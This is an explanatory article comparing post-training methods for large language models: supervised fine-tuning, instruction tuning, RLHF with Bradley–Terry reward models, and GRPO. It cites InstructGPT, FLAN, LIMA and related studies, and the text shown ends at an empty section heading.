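# Post-training methods for large language models: supervised fine-tuning, instruction tuning, RLHF and GRPO compared

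## What does post-training change in a pretrained model?

Post-training is the part of a large language model's training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In pretraining, developers fit the network to a vast collection of documents. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any text but is not much of an assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the same network further, using chosen examples or scores for its output, until it reliably answers questions, follows instructions or works through problems. The practice is older than the term, which, according to Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), came from OpenAI and first gained wide notice with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

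Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a score derived from people's preferences. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm that rates each answer against other answers to the same question. Treating the four as competing techniques is misleading, as a look at what a single training step does will show.

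### Predicting the next token

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the *probability* that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The network's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine them. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that much of the early post-training work started from, has 175 billion parameters. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

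Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in its training documents. The *loss* measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. For each batch of text, training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The corpora often contain 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. The loss does not distinguish a helpful answer from any other plausible continuation.

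### Why the train question may get no answer

Someone who gives a model the prompt "A train leaves at 14:20 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" wants the answer, 2 hours 45 minutes. But questions like this often appear in worksheets and exam papers, where the next line may be another question, such as one about a bus that leaves at 09:35. Pretraining rewards a base model for giving such a line a high probability.

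GPT-3 could continue a prompt instead of doing what it asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes outputs from GPT-3 and from InstructGPT, the version OpenAI post-trained on human demonstrations and preferences. Given a definition of "serendipity" and a request for a sentence using the word, GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When asked to turn a zucchini recipe into a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's missing last step, including the oven temperature. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might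 move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it is guessing at the pattern of a random webpage.

The problem was less uniform than these examples suggest. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts for contrast, and in one case they report how often the failure occurred. GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, but it answered the same question properly about half the time. An answer was one of several likely continuations, along with text resembling quizzes, forums and textbooks. Newer base models are also more flexible, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* attributes to better data mixtures and to midtraining, an intermediate stage on selected data. A current base model may well solve the train question, but it may then keep generating text. In the lecture's example, the prompt concerns the president of the United States in 2006, and Llama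 3.1 405B Base gives the right name but continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Post-training changed GPT-3's parameter values, and with them the probabilities of its outputs, but not its architecture. The contractors whom OpenAI hired as judges preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of the equally large GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of GPT-3's prompt, so careful prompting could recover part of the behaviour without training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. The InstructGPT paper gives consistent figures of 4.9 petaflop/s-days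 for the SFT model and 60 for the final one, against 3,640 for GPT-3. This evidence is indirect, since a compute budget does not measure what a model has learned, but together with the prompting result it makes a good case that post-training mostly unlocked existing abilities in InstructGPT.

### Policies, completions and rewards

Much of post-training uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and having its attempts scored. A *completion* is the text a model writes in response to a prompt. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over completions. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a completion is. For the train question, it could come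 from a person, a second network that predicts what people prefer, or a short program that checks for "2 h 45 min". Training is *on-policy* when it uses completions the current policy has just written, and *offline* when it uses a fixed set of stored completions.

Several methods also need to measure how far training has moved the policy from a *reference model*, a frozen earlier copy. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own completions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. For example, if the reference model gets the train question right 50% of the time and the policy gets it right 90% of the time, the divergence over the two outcomes, right and wrong, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the two models' probabilities were the same, and about 0.64 if the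 policy were right 99% of the time.

The result depends on the direction of the comparison, and averaging over the reference model's outputs instead gives 0.51 for the same pair of models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that pretraining amounts to minimising a KL divergence averaged over the training documents, which penalises a model for neglecting any kind of text they contain. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the policy's outputs. It penalises the policy for writing completions that are unlikely under the reference model, and much less for no longer writing completions that the reference model would produce.

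### One form for every update

With these terms in hand, it is possible to write the methods in a common form. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, give it as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here *q* is a question, *o* is a completion of |*o*| tokens, π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, 𝒟 is the source of the questions and completions, and *GC* is the *gradient coefficient*. Training finds the change in the parameters that would make each token of a text more probable, then multiplies that change by the coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and with a coefficient of zero the text has no effect.

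Suppose a toy policy has two possible completions for the train question, "2 h 45 min" and "2 h 85 min" (the result of subtracting 14.20 from 17.05 as decimals), each with probability 0.5. Each completion has one adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A step of size 1 with coefficient 1 on the right answer raises its probability to 0.73. A step of the same size with coefficient −1 on the wrong answer has the same effect, because any probability the wrong answer loses must go to the right one. The two steps are no longer equivalent in a real model, which has countless possible completions, because lowering the probability of one wrong answer doesn't determine which other completions gain.

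The methods in the table differ in where the text comes from, where its score comes from, and how the score becomes the coefficient. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples completions from a model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the early RLHF systems. Its coefficient is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected.

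| Method | Who writes the completion | Where the score comes from | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The authors of a fixed dataset | No explicit score; people chose the examples | Always 1 |
| RFT | The SFT model, sampled in advance | A rule that checks the answer | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| PPO | The current policy | A trained reward model | The advantage, which a second network helps to estimate |
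| GRPO | The current policy, several times per question | A trained reward model, in *DeepSeekMath* | The advantage relative to the group, plus a KL term |

On the train question, SFT would show the model a worked solution from the dataset and raise the probability of every token in it. RFT might sample eight solutions from the SFT model, keep the five that end in 2 h 45 min, and train on them as though a person had written them. PPO and GRPO would sample solutions from the current policy, and one that ends in 2 h 85 min could receive a negative coefficient, so that training makes it less likely. As Wang and colleagues point out, pretraining has a coefficient of 1 for every token, the same as SFT. SFT therefore uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but on different text.

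For PPO and GRPO, the common form is a simplification that holds exactly if the policy is updated once after each round of sampling. With more updates, both algorithms add a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. The form also makes clear a weakness that Shao and colleagues point out, which is that the coefficient is calculated as if the score were correct. They report that roughly 20 per cent of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning carefully labelled by trained annotators.

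They also tested whether the entries matter, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and two mathematics benchmarks. Their "online" RFT differs from ordinary RFT only in that the current policy writes the completions. The two did about equally well early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. This makes sense, since by then the policy had moved away from the SFT model and stored samples no longer reflected its behaviour. GRPO did better still, but that comparison is less clean because GRPO both changed the coefficient and replaced the answer-checking rule with a reward model trained on the rule's outputs.

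### Data, reward and optimiser

SFT means training on given completions with the coefficient fixed at 1. Instruction tuning is SFT on a particular kind of data. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences. GRPO is a rule for turning rewards into updates, and it works with rewards from any source.

One model can therefore go through several of these methods. DeepSeekMath's developers first instruction-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 776,000 mathematical examples and then ran GRPO on it. Their reward model was based on checks of correctness rather than human preferences, so this was GRPO without RLHF. They could have used a reward model built on human comparisons without changing the algorithm. Shao and colleagues note that scoring within a group suits reward models well because these usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Conversely, Wang and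 colleagues list PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF, among the methods for training on rewards that a program computes.

RLHF and GRPO are not direct alternatives, because RLHF refers to where the reward comes from and GRPO is an optimization algorithm. Comparing them still makes some sense because people often use "RLHF" to mean PPO with a reward model of human preferences, and "GRPO" to mean training on mathematics or code with automatic checking. Someone choosing between them usually has to decide whether the reward should come from human judgement or a program, and whether to use a second network or a group of sampled answers to estimate the expected reward against which the algorithm compares each completion.

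### From demonstrations to verifiable rewards

The emphasis among these sources of training signal has shifted over the years.

- 2017–2020: Researchers develop RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and then apply it to narrow language tasks such as summarisation, as Ouyang and colleagues recount.
- 2021: Instruction tuning on collections of public language tasks spreads, after several groups find that it improves performance on tasks outside the training set.
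- 2022–2023: The standard recipe has three stages, which Lambert gives as SFT on demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.
- 2024: Developers add further stages, among them reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward by checking an answer or running tests.
- 2025: Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning becomes the centrepiece.
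- 2026: Recipes split into many specialist models, which developers merge back into one.

Compute has also shifted towards post-training. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in an estimate reproduced by Lambert, puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 and 55 per cent by the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 to 7 per cent. The later quarters are projections, and the shares cover the workloads of two whole companies, so they are not directly comparable with the 2 per cent that InstructGPT needed. Even so, OpenAI argued in 2022 that post-training can teach a model little because it uses so little compute, and that premise no longer holds.

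## What do supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning teach?

In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose every answer the model learns from, so researchers can change the answers, train again and see what the model has learned. This is a more direct test than OpenAI's, which judged how much post-training could teach by how much compute it used.

### One example, step by step

An SFT example pairs a prompt with a *demonstration*, a completion that somebody thinks worth copying. For the train question, it could be just "2 h 45 min". A program first arranges the pair in a *chat template*, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark the start and end of the user's and assistant's turns. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new end-of-turn token because the base model's existing token for halting generation might have taken on other meanings in pretraining. When people use the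 trained model, the software puts their messages in the same template and stops generating at the end-of-turn token.

Developers usually count the loss only on the demonstration, a practice called *loss masking*. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, for example, trained on conversations but computed the loss on the model's turns alone. The loss for one example is

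$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*₁ to *x*_T are the tokens of the templated conversation and *m*_t is 1 for the tokens of the completion, including the end-of-turn token, and 0 for the rest. The probabilities still depend on the prompt, but training doesn't push the model towards writing prompts of its own, as GPT-3 did with its extra story assignments.

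Suppose a base model gives the tokens of the demonstration these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| h | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| min | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| End of turn | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The losses add up to 4.12, which is the negative logarithm of 0.016, the probability of the whole completion. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. At the third position, the gradient step raises the score of "45" in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. When the probability of "45" reaches 0.5, its loss is 0.69 and the increase is proportional to 0.5. At 0.99, the score hardly increases. So SFT changes a model most at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

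A real training step changes the scores indirectly, by updating parameters that all prompts share. A step on the train question therefore also shifts the probabilities for a question about a bus, and for many prompts unrelated to timetables. This spillover allows SFT to generalise, but it can also do damage. Training also affects the end-of-turn token, shown in the last row of the table. After enough examples, this token becomes likely once the answer is complete, and the model stops there.

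### Instruction tuning and unseen tasks

A model fine-tuned only on translation learns to translate. Instruction tuning relies on the model also generalizing to tasks that are not in its training data. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing text datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of identifying a review's sentiment. They called the tuned model FLAN. Tuning took less than 2 per cent as many training steps as pretraining.

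The test design is the most valuable part of the paper. Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and before testing on a cluster they trained a separate model without any of its datasets. For example, the model tested on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was trained without any inference datasets. They also excluded paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. Holding out a single dataset would have been a much weaker test, because similar datasets would have stayed in the training mix.

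FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is a better way to see what the tuning did.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, worked examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU, overlap with a reference) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (% exact answers) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
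| ANLI R1, inference (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

With a few examples in the prompt, the base model matched FLAN on translation and trivia. This suggests that it already had the ability, and that instruction tuning mostly made the examples unnecessary. That doesn't explain the results on natural language inference, where examples didn't help but tuning on other tasks still added eight points. On tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction is redundant, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets.

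The instructions themselves mattered. Across four held-out task clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, compared with 37.3 for a model trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions and 47.0 for one given only the task and dataset names instead. Training on more clusters also helped, up to the seven that Wei and colleagues tried, although sentiment analysis added little. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference.

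In Wei and colleagues' 2021 study, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning some 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Later results cast doubt on this as a general rule. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and 1,836 tasks, from a set that Chung and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Performance on MMLU, a held-out exam in 57 subjects, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before reaching the full set. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 50.3 per cent, against 41.4 per cent when tuned on the 2021 FLAN data. These results show that a small model can gain from instruction tuning, but they don't explain why the small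 models got worse in 2021, because T5 is a different family of models and the collection differs from FLAN in several ways.

Training on more tasks didn't help with everything. Performance on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models. The mix of examples also mattered. When Longpre and colleagues removed the examples with written-out reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 35.8 to 28.8.

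### Demonstrations of what users want

The FLAN datasets came from research benchmarks, which differ from what people ask assistants to do. For the SFT stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts from customers and contractors, with answers written by the contractors. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from FLAN, and separately on a million from a similar collection, T0. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, but worse than the SFT model. Classification and question answering, which dominate the public datasets, made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. The comparison favoured the SFT model, because the test prompts came from the same source as many of its demonstrations.

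Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its data and training should stop, but human ratings kept improving. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern and chose their model by reading its answers. The loss and the ratings probably diverge because the loss depends on one particular wording. If a held-out demonstration reads "2 h 45 min", a model that has become sure of "The journey takes 2 hours and 45 minutes" has a high loss on it, even though its answer is also correct.

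### Is it only form?

LIMA generalized the observation that a few demonstrations can have a large effect. According to its *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The examples had varied prompts and answers in a uniform style, and 750 of them came from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

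Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants available in April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, a 16-fold increase in data brought no improvement, but filtering the training answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding thirty conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty conversations are probably too few to teach a model to converse, so they more likely taught it which of its existing abilities to use.

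This argument has a gap, though, because it relies on judges' preferences, which style can easily sway. Gudibande and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the same kind of training did not improve the base model's performance and sometimes made it worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the fine-tuned model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

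More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. This supports LIMA's view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but undermines its main evidence that small-scale tuning matches the best systems. However, when Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling a factual benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply, approaching ChatGPT's. Narrow data can evidently improve a narrow skill, whether by teaching the model something new or by drawing out what it had already learned.

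*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. On school mathematics, the task-specific model was far more accurate, but an AI judge using LIMA's judging prompt preferred the LIMA-style answers, many of which were wrong. A thousand examples can teach either a style of answering or a way of solving problems, depending on their content, and a preference test may reward only the style.

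### New facts and invented ones

People who write example answers for SFT know things that the model doesn't. If a contractor includes the birthplace of an obscure painter in an answer, SFT raises the probability of that birthplace whether or not anything in pretraining supports it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and collected both its most likely answers and random samples. They classed a fact as Unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs with different shares of Unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

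The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. After that, each further Unknown fact it learned made it worse at recalling facts it already had. A linear equation described the accuracy, in per cent, well:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

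Here *N*_Kn and *N*_Unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is Known and half Unknown, the equation gives 40.6 per cent when the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent when it has fitted every example.

In the worst case, after 50 passes over nothing but Unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56 per cent of test questions about facts it had reliably recalled before, down from 96 per cent with early stopping. Removing the Unknown examples prevented much of the damage from longer training but made no difference if training stopped early. Gekhman and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a hallucination, a plausible invention, and they tested one model on short facts, so the coefficients won't carry over to an assistant that writes essays. The finding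 that learning Unknown facts increases wrong answers is still convincing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from other work, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in contexts where they were irrelevant.

Accuracy also depended on which Known facts were used for training. Training only on facts the model always got right produced 40.5 per cent accuracy, while training on facts it sometimes got right produced 43.6 per cent. SFT seems to have made the model more reliable at recalling facts it knew less well, even if it added no knowledge.

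### Demonstrations that show the working

In all these experiments the demonstrations were short or conversational. Since 2025, a lot of SFT has used *reasoning traces*, long records of a model working through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek released an early example in January 2025, a set of smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. This is *distillation*, in which a strong *teacher* model writes the demonstrations for a weaker *student*. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), the student learns to reproduce both the trace and the answer. The loss is the same as before, but nearly all of the tokens come from the trace. For the train question, the trace might be: "From 14:20 to 17:00 is 2 h 40 min, and 5 more minutes make 2 h 45 min." A student that learns to count up to the full hour can use the method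 on any timetable, not just for this question. Traces for hard problems can be far longer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) uses traces of up to 32,000 tokens on about 500,000 mathematical problems, all checked for a correct final answer.

The results suggest that SFT teaches more than style. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces* reports that SFT alone gives competitive reasoning performance in smaller models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which models did substantially worse, or generalised poorly, when their training data omitted the intermediate reasoning steps. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that chat tuning mostly alters a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

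The reasoning studies do, however, agree with LIMA on quantity. The survey concludes that the structure and quality of traces matter more than their number, and that adding data sometimes hurts. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used mathematical traces from Qwen3 models and found that training repeatedly on a small set improved the student more reliably than spreading the same training budget over more traces. This held with both a weak teacher and a stronger one. Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer did no harm. This suggests that the student was learning how to work through a long solution, for which the final answer matters little. It doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant, because a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps.

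That would also explain an apparent conflict with the work on new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on examples unfamiliar to the model did harm. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues almost the reverse for reasoning. It claims that keeping only the steps to which the student model already assigns high probability discards the teacher's best contributions, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem. Its evidence is weaker than its argument, since it shows only that the student's loss on the opening tokens of a teacher's reasoning did not predict accuracy after training. But the two positions are compatible, because an unfamiliar fact helps with one question and may encourage guessing on others, while an unfamiliar step can help with many problems and often builds on skills the student already has.

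The superficial hypothesis therefore holds in a modified form. SFT is poor at storing facts but good at establishing habits, including working methods that raise accuracy as well as tone and layout. These experiments can't settle whether the student already had those methods in latent form, because none of them shows what the base model could have done with unlimited attempts.

### What imitation leaves out

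Some weaknesses of SFT come from the loss itself, whatever the data. The loss treats every demonstrated token as correct. If one in ten demonstrations of the train question ended in "2 h 85 min", the model would minimize the loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.1. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true, and it treats the tokens in a careless phrase the same as those in the decisive step of a proof. Filtering the data helps, but the quality of the answers is then judged before training, when choosing which demonstrations to keep.

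SFT also has no way to use a bad answer as a negative example. A developer who has failed attempts with notes on what went wrong can only leave them out or train on them as if they were good. Training on a demonstration does lower the probability of other completions, but the amount depends on how likely they were, not on how wrong they are. For example, training on "2 h 45 min" lowers the probability of "165 minutes", which is also correct, as much as that of an equally likely mistake.

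The last weakness is that the model learns to predict each token of an answer from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, but in use it has to predict from its own. If it begins an answer with "17.05 minus 14.20", which careful demonstrators seldom do, it has had little training in how to continue. The risk grows with length. If a model had a 1 per cent chance at each token of straying from the kind of text it was trained on, it would finish a 100-token answer without straying 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. Many such departures are harmless, and reasoning traces in which the teacher notices and corrects an error give the student something to imitate when it goes wrong, though the errors in them are the teacher's. To practise on its own errors, the model has to write the completions itself, as it does in reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and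 something else has to assess them.

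## How do human comparisons become a reward model?

Unlike SFT, RLHF assesses completions. It uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a completion and returns a reward. Developers train this network on human judgements, which they usually collect as comparisons. A person reads two or more completions of the same prompt and picks the best one or ranks them.

### Why compare and not grade?

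People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers will have an opinion even if they can't write verse, and no program could settle the question. Comparisons therefore let a model learn from contractors' judgement of answers they couldn't have written themselves, whereas SFT is limited to the answers they can write.

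Grading answers would draw on the same ability, but one person's four out of five is another's three, and standards slip over a long day. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers at once, so their personal scale matters much less. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so raters had to choose. Developers then usually reduce the response to a *chosen* and a *rejected* answer, which discards the strength of the preference.

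### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning comparisons into scores in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and A beats B with probability *p*_A/(*p*_A + *p*_B). An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so the model writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r*. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential then gives

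$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training looks for the scores that make the judgements people actually gave as probable as possible. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*_c and rejected answer *y*_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

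Two answers to the train question, "2 h 45 min" and "165 minutes", are both correct, but most people would probably prefer the first. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that 73 per cent of labellers will choose "2 h 45 min". The loss is 0.31 when a labeller chooses that answer and 1.31 when a labeller chooses "165 minutes". The gradient step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer "2 h 45 min", these updates cancel out when the difference in scores is about 1.

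The difference between two scores therefore measures how often people prefer one answer to the other, not how much better it is. If everybody found one answer very slightly better, its score would end up far higher. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss also doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another.

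The model also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C just as often, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time. Lambert points out that real preferences can be circular when the choices are complicated. People may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Developers replace the layer that computes token probabilities with a small one that computes a single number from the network's internal state at the final token. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model has already learned about text.

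### InstructGPT's comparisons

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset must therefore have held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

These pairs are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use it for eight separate updates. The researchers prevented this overfitting by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch item and averaging the loss over them. This also meant the network had to process each answer only once, instead of once for every pair.

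"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. The smaller model saved a great deal of compute, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

### One score for people who disagree

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on the better answer 72.6 per cent of the time, and members of a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high for such a difficult task. Researchers in an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about as often.

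Such disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, agreement of 72.6 per cent means that about 84 per cent side with the majority each time. A model that always picked the majority's answer would then match a random labeller in 84 per cent of cases. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the same model would match one in only 73 per cent. The actual reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of labellers whose judgements they had trained on, which is close to the limit under the second assumption and well below it under the first. The comparisons don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because OpenAI collected only one opinion on most of them.

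The reward model predicted the preferences of labellers outside its training data with 69.6 per cent accuracy. The small drop suggests that it had learned something the contractors had in common. But they were a narrow group of about 40 people, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions, and the prompts came from customers admitted through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that all of these people shaped the result. For instance, their instructions favoured answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT gave a noncommittal answer when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

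A single score also hides disagreement between users. If 60 per cent of users want just the journey time and 40 per cent want to see the working, the Bradley–Terry difference is 0.41 in favour of the bare answer. It would also be 0.41 if all users were almost indifferent and chose the bare answer six times in ten. A policy that maximises the score gives everyone the bare answer in both cases, though in the first case 40 per cent of users wanted the working. Lambert adds that the same number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. He connects the problem with Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can merge individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. A larger sample of labellers would make the average more representative, but the average would still hide the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that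 adapt to the preferences of particular groups, although somebody would then have to decide which groups.

### When models do the comparing

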